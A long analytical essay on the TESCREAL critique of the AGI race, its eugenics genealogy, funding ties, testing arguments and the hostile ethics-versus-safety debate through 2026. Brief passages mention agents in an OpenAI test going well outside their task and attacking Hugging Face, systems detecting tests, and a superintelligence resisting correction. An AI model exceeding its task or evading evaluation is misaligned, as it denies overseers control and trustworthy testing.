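Gebru and Torres (2024) published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in First Monday, an online journal about the internet. At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym began as shorthand because they kept having to explain how each person in the paper belonged to several movements. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation.

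Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to the paper, describes the seven roughly like this:

- **Transhumanism:** people should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, and eventually something more than human.
- **Extropianism:** a libertarian version of transhumanism, organised from 1988, that sees no natural limit to intelligence or lifespan and trusts free markets to get there.
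- **Singularitarianism:** AI that improves itself will overtake people, after which the world will change too fast for anyone to follow.
- **Cosmism:** our descendants, many of them digital, will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. The paper deals with the modern version, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in 2010.
- **Rationalism:** people can train themselves to reason better, using probability theory and a knowledge of their own biases. The community grew up around LessWrong, a blog Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
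- **Effective altruism:** the movement to do the most good began with global poverty, and many of its leaders later turned to the far future.
- **Longtermism:** future generations deserve priority, and by one of Bostrom's estimates they could include as many as 10<sup>58</sup> digital people.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) writes that Gebru and Torres used writings by leading figures, investigative journalism about funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold the TESCREAL ideologies and may never have heard of them. But they claim that these ideologies still drive the race to build AGI, because they shaped the people who set its goals and paid for it.

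### From Galton to AGI

Eugenics began with Francis Galton, an English scientist who argued in 1869 that ability is inherited and that well-chosen marriages could produce a highly gifted race. He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Some governments later pursued it by force. California sterilised people it judged "unfit" from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model.

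Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. The second came with genetic engineering, which promised to change people within a single generation and left the decision to individuals. The biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves. His 1957 essay gave transhumanism its name and said that control of heredity would let the human species "transcend itself". He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

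The last step links transhumanism to AI. In 2007 Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, and he wanted to build what he called "transhuman AGI". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected the connection with eugenics to be subtle, and was surprised and saddened to find "a direct link".

Huxley's part in this is easy to confirm, but it is weak evidence that transhumanism is eugenic. He also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society, and that doesn't make wildlife conservation eugenic. It matters more how much of the old eugenics survives in transhumanism. Torres says transhumanism is uncontroversially a form of "liberal eugenics", and some philosophers who favour genetic enhancement use that term themselves. But the worst thing about the Californian programme was that officials operated on people who had no say, and a movement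 that leaves the choice to each person has dropped that, at least on paper. Torres replies that a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom in practice. That could happen, for instance if schools and employers turned away people whose parents had refused to enhance them, but it is a prediction about a policy that no country has tried.

The step to AGI is weaker. McCarthy and his colleagues proposed machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities" in 1955, two years before Huxley's essay, so people wanted general machine intelligence before transhumanism had a name. Gebru says there were eugenicist undertones in AI from McCarthy onwards, but undertones are weaker evidence than a direct link would be. The paper is more convincing about the later revival of this goal. By the 2000s most researchers had stopped promising human-level machines, and the people who took the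 goal up again included Goertzel and Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI and later co-founded DeepMind. The revival owed a good deal to people with transhumanist hopes.

### Do the old prejudices survive?

Gebru and Torres also say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the first eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. This claim is about living people, so it doesn't depend on Huxley.

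Some of the evidence is ugly. Torres found messages from 1996 on the Extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom wrote one of them in his early twenties and apologised for it in 2023. Several longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book notorious for its claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from candidates with an IQ of 100, the average, and awarded points only for IQs above 120. Torres also cites Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired much of effective altruism, for a 1985 book that defended ending the lives of some disabled newborns.

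These examples show that some prominent people held such views and that some organisations had an unhealthy interest in IQ, but not how common the views are. "Widespread" is a claim about proportions, which a collection of the worst statements from seven movements over thirty years can't establish. We would learn much more from a survey of AI researchers' attitudes that included a comparison group from another well-paid technical profession. Without that group, it would be hard to tell whether any prejudice the survey found came from transhumanism or from society in general.

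### The people, the money and the two futures

The financial links are the best documented part of the paper. Peter Thiel, the investor, gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. He, Musk and Tallinn were also early investors in DeepMind. Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, later gave it $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million in about its first year, including $500 million from companies owned by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 amid fraud.

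So people from these movements helped start three of the leading AI companies, but ordinary commercial money soon overtook theirs. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and eugenics isn't needed to explain why Microsoft wanted a share of the fastest-growing product in its industry.

Small sums can still buy influence, and Open Philanthropy's grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board. But the board's history shows the limits of that influence. In November 2023 the directors, two of whom had ties to effective altruism, fired Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days.

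Some of the links are loose. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a charity whose director advises xAI. A reader who skims the list could think effective altruists financed xAI.

Gebru and Torres also argue that these people share a vision of the future in which AGI either ends disease and death and lets humanity fill the stars, or kills everyone. They call this paradise and this apocalypse two sides of the same coin, because both make AGI the most important thing in the world and can become reasons for the right people to build it first. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called doom the "default outcome" of a misaligned superintelligence, but he still wanted someone to build an aligned one.

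Gebru thinks this explains Musk, whom others call inconsistent. In her account, he warns of apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading company, then starts his own company. He did this after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and again in 2023, when he signed the letter calling for a pause and then founded xAI. Gebru said he announced xAI the next day, while Globaia puts it three months later, but the longer gap doesn't undermine her point. The pattern fits Musk well and Amodei fairly well, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build superintelligence.

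### Can anyone test a system meant to do everything?

The paper ends by urging researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. The reasoning comes from engineering. A drug company tests a pill for a particular illness at a particular dose. It could not design a trial for a pill meant to treat everything, because it could not say which patients to enrol or what counted as success.

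For self-driving cars, the description of the job is called an operational design domain, and it states the conditions in which the car should work, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. Testers can then drive in those conditions many times and estimate how often the car fails. They can also tell the owner when not to use it. In *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposes extending the method to AI systems in general.

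Gebru and Torres say a system meant to perform any task has no such domain. Testing a chatbot on 10,000 questions shows its makers how often it fails on questions like those, but they can't know whether users will ask similar ones. Gebru and Torres give the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems "and more". Users got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

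One reply is that people use general-purpose products safely all the time. Nobody tests a laptop for every job it might do. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise discharge notes can define that task and test the model on it, much as Gebru and Torres recommend. This works when the buyer limits the use, but not for a chatbot that a company offers to hundreds of millions of people for any purpose, including medical advice.

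Developers can also test a model for specific dangers, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer, without listing all its uses. These tests are useful but can miss things. If a model fails to produce an attack, it may be unable to, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

Safety advocates have a similar worry for different reasons. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues argued in Science in 2024 that governance should address AI systems that "cannot be safely tested". Gebru and Torres object that nobody has said what the system is for. The safety advocates worry more about a system capable enough to detect that it is being tested, or to do damage during a test. The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates both problems, since it began during a test in which the agents went well outside the task OpenAI had set them.

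Khlaaf, now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has also said AGI is too ill-defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically", according to the AI Now Institute's *DeepMind’s 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics*. That is true of the term but less true of any particular model, which can be given specific tasks however vague its maker's ambitions are.

The recommendation also has a drawback. A ban on unscoped systems would rule out the general models that now translate, write code and prove theorems, and many users would miss them. Gebru and Torres would answer that narrower tools can do these jobs better and that investors ignore them. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had lost interest because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, even though large models handled those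 languages badly.

An engineer could accept this whole argument about scope and still think the claim that AGI descends from eugenics is nonsense. Meta released Galactica while LeCun, who doesn't believe the extinction warnings, worked there.

### How effective altruism built a field

Before the TESCREAL paper, Gebru wrote about effective altruism in "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", an essay published in Wired at the end of November 2022, a few weeks after FTX collapsed. She argued that the movement's billionaires had paid companies to build the systems they said they feared, and that research priorities follow the funding. One of her examples was a workshop at a leading AI conference that offered $100,000 in prizes for papers on AI safety, far more than academics are usually offered.

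Her irritation predated the essay. At the Truthdig event she recalled a conversation more than ten years earlier with someone who had heard Thiel speak at an effective altruism conference. The person told her that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence made AI the most important thing to work on, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous but could ignore it then. By 2023, she said, the same people were behind so much of the field's funding that they were "preventing me from doing my job".

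Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community forms and maintains itself. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), appeared in First Monday in the same month as the TESCREAL paper. It examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

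They begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading papers other members have posted. Eventually she realises that the community which guided her career is also shaping what companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

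Ahmed and her co-authors conclude that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. The community's activities reinforce each other. A forecast that AGI is near makes a safety career look urgent, career advisers send people into the field, and the recruits write papers and enter competitions that produce more forecasts. Grants from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to many of the community's organisations sped this up in 2022. The community continued after FTX failed and the fund dissolved.

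Effective altruists have noticed the change themselves. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on their forum, describes a retreat where newcomers asked whether any charities actually work, while most of the programme was about AI safety and AI policy. The writer also notes that 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organisation, has made AI its strategic focus.

None of this shows that the safety advocates are wrong, since every research field recruits students and gives prizes, and AI ethics has its own foundations and conferences. But it does affect how much weight their agreement should carry. If a hundred researchers read the same book in the same student groups and then agree that AI is likely to kill people, they haven't formed a hundred independent opinions. Outside academic reviewers might catch errors that members miss. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests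 that by building their own intellectual world, the researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

This explanation has trouble accounting for Hinton and Bengio, who Gebru herself says weren't in the bundle. Torres remembers struggling, as a longtermist, to get people like Hinton and Bengio to take superintelligence seriously. Gebru says that Bengio was suddenly in "full-blown Doomer mode" after speaking to Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, and that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. Those contacts may have influenced them, but both men say that progress in language models changed their minds. Because they had resisted the community's arguments for years, their agreement is better evidence for those arguments than the agreement of people who grew up inside the community.

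### Do the seven belong together?

Ozy Brennan's essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine Asterisk, is the most detailed reply to Torres. Brennan concedes that the label is useful for explaining Silicon Valley to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it kills people. But they share assumptions that most of the public doesn't, such as that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants should spread across the stars. In the same way, Republicans and Democrats would both look like liberal democrats to a medieval peasant.

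Brennan's main complaint is that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. But a widely shared belief doesn't predict a person's more specific views. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman, and some donate a fifth of their salary for malaria nets.

Torres answers that the two camps disagree mostly about probability. Accelerationists think AGI probably won't kill everyone and doomers think it probably will, but both want much the same digital, space-faring future if it doesn't. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's view that the visions of effective altruists and accelerationists are "more or less identical". Emphasising that shared vision is reasonable for someone trying to understand the culture, but for someone deciding on a law, the difference between stopping AI and speeding it up is more important.

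Brennan also answers the charge that longtermists would sacrifice living people for a distant utopia. Torres says that one reason for leaving was reading about violent utopian movements, because almost any means can seem justified if the end is utopia. Brennan replies that what longtermists actually do is tame, such as raising money and lobbying governments, and that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. Brennan adds that no significant number of people have rearranged their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Gebru's conversation shows that some people did argue from odds like that. Most who work on the problem now think the danger is large and close, so their case doesn't rest on longtermism.

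In defending their own position, Torres also distinguishes longtermism from concern for the future. Torres argues that a person can care about climate change and nuclear waste storage for the sake of future generations without feeling obliged to fill the universe with people. A person can also worry about AI in the same way.

Brennan's essay mostly answers Torres's articles and does not address the descent from eugenics or the argument about testing. Brennan also attacks Torres at length for wanting to halt technological progress. Halting it may be a bad idea, but that has no bearing on who funded DeepMind. Brennan says at one point that the real disagreement is about facts, and later that it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The first answer is better, because Torres and the longtermists would still disagree about AI even if they wanted the same utopia.

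### History, motive and danger

Much of the quarrel over the paper comes from treating different kinds of claim as one. Who named transhumanism, who wrote the 1996 messages and who paid for OpenAI are historical questions that anyone with the documents can check. Whether eugenic ideals drive the companies now is a question about motive. Jaiswal quotes Gebru and Torres's statement that the ideologies "drive the AGI race". To support it, Gebru and Torres would need evidence of decisions that the ideologies explain better than profit and scientific curiosity do.

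A link to eugenics doesn't settle whether AI could kill people. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and AI ethics researchers routinely use it to measure bias without worrying about where it came from. A superintelligence that resisted correction would be just as dangerous if a eugenicist had been the first to warn of it. Gebru and Torres could fairly say that they were only trying to explain the race to build AGI and who it harms, not to disprove the danger, but other people do use their paper to dismiss it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think these ideologies undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on alignment. The history might damage that work's moral standing, but its intellectual standing depends on whether its arguments are good.

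Later scholarship is divided on motive. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, adopts Gebru and Torres's account of where the field came from and says that fear of apocalypse has spurred members of the TESCREAL bundle to build AGI first. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that longtermism can lead people either to criticise AGI as a threat to humanity's future or to pursue it as a necessity. Longtermism alone therefore can't explain why companies chose to race.

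*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. It examines how essays such as one Altman wrote in 2024 make AGI seem like the natural next step in human progress. Altman starts with people learning to "melt sand" for computer chips and ends with thinking machines, leaving out the choices made by particular firms with particular investors to satisfy. Gebru partly agrees. She told the Truthdig audience that the ideology suits billionaires because their role in it is to save humanity rather than give up their money. An idea can spread because it is convenient for rich people, even if it isn't the reason they got rich.

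People can also oppose the goal of AGI without deciding whether it is tied to eugenics. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), for example, argues that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to say what their work is for and who should decide.

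## How did the public debate become hostile?

The debate turned hostile when people began arguing about each other's motives as well as about AI. Critics accused safety advocates of serving billionaires or following a dangerous ideology. Some effective altruists answered that the critics argued in bad faith, or that the harms they studied were too small to bother with. The anger came in bursts, usually after an open letter or a resignation put AI in the news. But one of the harshest attacks on Timnit Gebru, one of the critics, came from a publication that was also dismissive of AI safety.

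### The Twitter threads of 2021 and 2022

In October 2021 Torres, who had once written a book defending longtermism, published an essay in the magazine Aeon that called it possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. In January 2022 Gebru quoted the essay in a Twitter thread criticising longtermism and the AI safety field. Her thread grew out of a conversation in which everyone had agreed that comparing sentient AIs with disabled people was harmful.

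Someone posted on an effective altruist forum about Gebru's thread and asked for a kind, thoughtful response. The poster warned that Gebru was a respected researcher and that personal attacks on her would make the movement look bad. Habiba Islam, a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, had replied on Twitter that of course people should be working on the harms of today's technology too, and described effective altruists as caring people who wanted to help others.

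Another forum member thought Islam had conceded too much to "someone who will probably never be satisfied". This commenter saw strong arguments that the present harms of technology were "vastly overstated", and wrote that even if they weren't, poverty, factory farming and existential risk deserved the effort more. The commenter also thought that Gebru relied on emotional appeals and distrusted impartial reason, and that effective altruists should therefore stop pretending they had no conflict with "woke" ideology. Someone else complained that Gebru had attacked a straw man. That person had read a great deal of longtermist writing and had never seen anyone seriously propose choosing a minuscule cut in extinction risk over lifting a billion people out of poverty.

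None of this was abusive, and the request for kindness seems to have been sincere. But Gebru had measured some of those harms herself. It was hostile, even in polite wording, to tell other people that the harms were mostly exaggerated and that she objected because she was suspicious of reason.

Gebru had already faced worse hostility. The Verge reported in March 2021 that people had harassed her online after she lost her job at Google. Most of the public had not yet heard of the argument over extinction, so the harassment is weak evidence of how safety advocates behave. But it helps explain why she might not have welcomed more strangers telling her on Twitter that she was wrong.

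### The pause letter

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than it for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within three days, including Bengio and Musk. The institute made its case partly through questions, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous reprinted in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). One was whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The institute wrote that nobody should leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

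Bender answered on Twitter the same week. She was glad the signatories had asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, but she called the questions that followed "unhinged" hype that helped the companies sell their products. She and her co-authors had a particular reason to be annoyed, because the letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support a claim about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence", though the paper had warned people against seeing intelligence in such systems.

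In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also said the letter relied on questionable assumptions and presented a view of AI that benefited the institute's supporters. Musk's foundation was one of the institute's major donors. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she added.

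The paper's four listed authors published a joint reply on 31 March, which DAIR (2023) hosts. They agreed that unelected tech leaders shouldn't make the decisions, and they supported several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, pointing out that they had proposed the same thing in 2021. But they said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter addressed none of the harm already happening. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers and those traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems.

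Much of the reply was about who had written and signed the letter. It called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" and described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation, generally aligned with a vision of trillions of digital people in space. It said academics enjoying the AI boom shouldn't make the decisions either, because most of them were "financially beholden to Silicon Valley". This was a serious accusation against colleagues, and the reply gave no evidence about any signatory's finances.

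The two sides had little goodwill left. In a footnote, the critics complained that the letter described eugenics, a practice that has harmed real people for more than a century, as only "potentially catastrophic". They were right to dislike the clumsy wording, but a friendlier reader would have noticed that the two sides agreed about eugenics. The letter had named it, alongside human cloning, as something society had rightly stopped, to show that a pause on AI was possible.

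Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said that citing a paper to support one sentence didn't mean its authors endorsed the letter. This answered the complaint about the citation but not the one about the letter's priorities.

In a later paper about the exchange, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas note that some of the "most deeply felt" criticism of the letter came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's risks to society. Yudkowsky, at the other end of AI safety, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in Time that governments should be willing to bomb an illegal data centre, even at some risk of nuclear war.

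### The Pirate Wires essay

Nine days after the letter came out, an essay in Pirate Wires (2023) attacked Gebru for her response to it. Pirate Wires is a technology publication founded by Mike Solana, an executive at Peter Thiel's investment firm. The essay said Gebru's real objection to the letter came mostly from "her enormous ego", and that she thought the attention white men were getting belonged to her. It called the way she talked about white men racist and said her work would get as much respect as she had shown the people building AI.

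This is a cruder version of the same kind of argument that the critics used against the letter. It explains someone's claims by her supposed motives. Gebru had signed a page of specific complaints about labour, data and corporate power, and even if she were vain, that wouldn't make any of them false.

The essay is a poor example of hostility from AI safety advocates, though, because it also attacked Yudkowsky. It called him the chief of the "anti-AI zealots" among the Bay Area rationalists and claimed he would rather provoke a nuclear war than allow further AI research. But it credited him with writing more cogently about the danger than almost anyone else. It objected to people who wanted to slow the industry down, including both Gebru and Yudkowsky.

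### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text on 30 May 2023, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed it.

Effective altruists welcomed the statement. A commenter on a forum post titled *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* was "really heartened" to see signatories from outside the usual circle, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. The commenter had also signed the pause letter, but thought a simple statement would make it easier to build a broad coalition.

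The brief statement left out everything the critics cared about, including discrimination and workers. Its signatories included Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who were both still building the technology. In June, Gebru called the warnings a diversion. Researchers at FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, issued their own statement about the harms of AI. Only a few weeks earlier, Hinton had angered Whittaker by saying that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his.

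Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied on Twitter that AI posed many urgent risks, including systemic bias, and that societies could manage several at once. His reply was conciliatory, and most of the signatories may well have agreed with it. But they had signed a sentence that named only extinction as a risk from AI, and critics were reacting to its wording.

### Bender's objection to the word "schism"

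By the summer of 2023, journalists were asking Bender about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. She disliked the question enough to write an essay about it, and OODA Loop, a technology news site, reprinted the opening. She argued that the word "schism" implies the two groups were once one, which she said they never were.

Bender is right that neither group split from the other. Buolamwini and Gebru were building on earlier research into discrimination and technology, while Yudkowsky and Bostrom came from futurist mailing lists and philosophy. The word "schism" implies that the two groups once belonged together, that they have equal claims to what they shared, and that reconciling would return things to normal. Bender thought this framing also hid important research, since it presented people who documented actual harms as one side in a debate about rogue machines.

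Bender corrected the story of how the conflict began, but she didn't show that there was no conflict, because two groups can fight bitterly without ever having been united. Bristow and colleagues are also right to call AI ethics and AI safety "overlapping" communities, since some people work on both.

### An April Fool's joke

Bender and Hanna host *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, a podcast on which they read AI hype aloud to make fun of it. Gebru filled in for Bender on the episode recorded on 1 April 2024. In the transcript, which DAIR published with the podcast, Gebru opens by announcing that she and Hanna were "going all in on AI safety". Hanna said they had finally seen the light and would put all their resources into stopping AI from replacing humanity. Gebru then gave up the pretence because she could hardly get the words out.

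Gebru and Hanna mainly attacked Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" had appeared the previous autumn. Gebru called him and people like him "these bozos", and Hanna said she could picture him snorting cocaine off a desk. They mentioned safety advocates mostly as part of the same circle as Andreessen. Gebru said Yudkowsky's claim to fame was writing Harry Potter fan fiction, yet he could get an article about bombing data centres into Time. She described Andreessen's dispute with Yudkowsky and Bostrom as a fight within a family she didn't want to be close to, and predicted that they would talk it over at a party and shake hands over "a couple of million dollars".

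This mocks safety advocates as being in it for the money, which is unfair to Yudkowsky, who has spent years trying to stop what Andreessen invests in. The episode also included some real argument. When Gebru compared Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder with the longtermist concern for unborn digital people, Hanna said Andreessen's argument was slightly different, because he was talking about people AI might save now or in the near future.

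Andreessen's list of enemies included both "tech ethics" and "existential risk", so he was denouncing both sides, as Pirate Wires had done about six months earlier. Gebru thought he was addressing only the existential risk camp. "He's not even addressing us," she said, but Hanna pointed out later in the episode that he had listed both.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives".

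NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes the thread at length. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped the stakes. He said people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving the models.

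Coxon seems to have anticipated his critics. He told readers that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that, if anything, executives toned down their fears in public. He later told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do.

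His posts reached an enormous audience. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said two days later that 100 million people had seen them. By 13 September the count was 169 million views, or 28 times as many as for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blog. (X counts views, and one person can account for several, so the number of people was probably lower.)

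Anthropic employees then agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He also said he thought the risk from present models was low, which many people who repeated his 10% left out. Samuel Marks, who also works at Anthropic, said more senior employees were generally more worried, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, as paddo noted.

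That combination made critics more suspicious. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), Thomas Dekeyser, who teaches at the University of Southampton and has written a history of people who refused machines, wondered why everyone was discussing rogue AI instead of the company that had created the conditions for it. He said the story of existential risk made AI seem "ultrapowerful", which helped companies seeking investment. He was polite and didn't accuse anyone of lying. The interviewer, Ayesha Rascoe, told listeners that Anthropic gives money to NPR.

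Others were ruder, including a column in The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* that described Hubinger as "a guy employed to convince it not to" kill everyone. It said AI firms wouldn't be the first weapons makers or "the first cult leaders to profit from predictions of apocalypse". It also brought up Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from Yudkowsky's blog about a future AI that punishes everyone who didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it for years, which The Contrarian found very funny. The story makes Yudkowsky look odd, but it has no bearing on whether Hubinger's estimate is any good.

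Talking Points Memo mocked the percentages people gave for the odds of human extinction from AI, comparing them to a "dorm room late-night bullshit session" and imagining researchers introducing themselves with their estimates. The mockery included a real criticism, that nobody knows how to calculate such a number and most people offering one know little about the fields they expect the disaster to come from. Gary Marcus had said the same. In a passage quoted by Science and Culture Today, Marcus also wrote that doomers were "fabulous at getting publicity" and at raising money, but he doubted that they had any idea how to change anything.

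Some critics attacked Coxon for being junior. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball found it odd that the resignation of a "junior researcher" had caused such a panic, and called Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers". He admitted that this didn't apply to Hinton, who had told the BBC's *Newsnight* that an estimate above 10% was "not unreasonable". The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, responded only with "Wow. Oh my god." Ball's complaint about the interview is fair, since a presenter should ask where such a number comes from. His complaint about rank is weaker, because critics have spent years asking the public to listen to workers inside these companies, most of whom are junior.

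Zeteo, the journalist Mehdi Hasan's news site, tried to hold a proper debate by publishing two essays on consecutive days. In one, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares repeated the warning from his book with Yudkowsky. He said a weaker claim, that the chance of extinction is at least 10%, had become mainstream among AI researchers. He asked why companies that were so worried didn't just stop.

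Marx (2026) replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, whose headline continued "So It Can Fill Its Pockets". Marx compared Coxon's fears to the plot of a science fiction film. According to the subheading, stories of rogue agents generated press coverage and impressed investors, and the greater threat was the environmental damage done by the companies.

The essays by Marx and Soares, which Zeteo introduced as two sides of a contentious issue, don't directly oppose each other. Marx criticizes the AI companies' motives. Soares doesn't work for an AI company and wants governments to shut down the companies' most ambitious projects, so he has little reason to promote them. Both writers distrust the companies' leaders, and a reader could finish both essays believing that the industry exaggerates for money and that it might kill everyone.

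Some people disagreed with Coxon without questioning his motives. Sara Hooker told NDTV that extinction wasn't a credible risk and asked why people were so focused on one future event instead of the evidence. She was more critical of the companies' bosses, who in her view couldn't tell everyone else to stop while continuing themselves. That autumn, the journalist Jesse Singal advised readers in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that some smart people took the threat seriously and others thought it was hysterical nonsense.

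The insults continued in November on Durán's podcast. Gebru compared herself to someone in a zombie apocalypse, trying to work out who hadn't yet been bitten by the story of the machine god. She said billionaires worry about the end of the world because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them. Durán himself was cruder, saying the AI story showed what people could achieve by investing early in "a Harry Potter sex cult in Berkeley", presumably a reference to the rationalists around Yudkowsky.

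### Is the hostility one-sided?

Shortly after the extinction statement of May 2023, a writer on an effective altruist forum described a week of hostility on Twitter, nearly all of which seemed to come from the ethics side. The writer had hoped the two camps would form a coalition and was upset. In the writer's reading, Gebru had again insinuated that the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, was a eugenicist. When the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone tried to make peace, Mitchell responded, according to the writer, with confusion at the idea that anyone in AI ethics behaved in an extreme way.

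The writer concluded that safety advocates could no longer stay passive, and that if the other player keeps cheating, it's probably time to start doing the same. The writer suggested calling out bullying, rebutting Torres publicly and considering legal action in the most severe cases. The writer also admitted that they might have noticed more hostility because they were looking for it, and asked for evidence against the claim.

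One respondent generally disliked what little they had seen of the critics' tone, but thought the critics sometimes had a point. Several prominent people in AI safety held views that implied, at least in theory, that it could be worth risking a catastrophe for a small chance of creating huge numbers of happy digital people. The respondent found this frightening, and thought correcting misrepresentations would win people over only if the real views weren't also offensive. They said Torres got things wrong but understood the philosophy and sometimes found real weaknesses in it.

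They also discussed the word "eugenicist". In one of his books, MacAskill takes it as obvious that a woman should wait a few weeks to conceive if a child conceived now would have terrible migraines. Some people call any preference of that kind "eugenics", so the label might be literally accurate. One participant still thought it misleading and unfair to use the word without explaining it, because most people who hear it think of something very different. Another participant doubted that the loudest critics mattered much and preferred to get on with the work.

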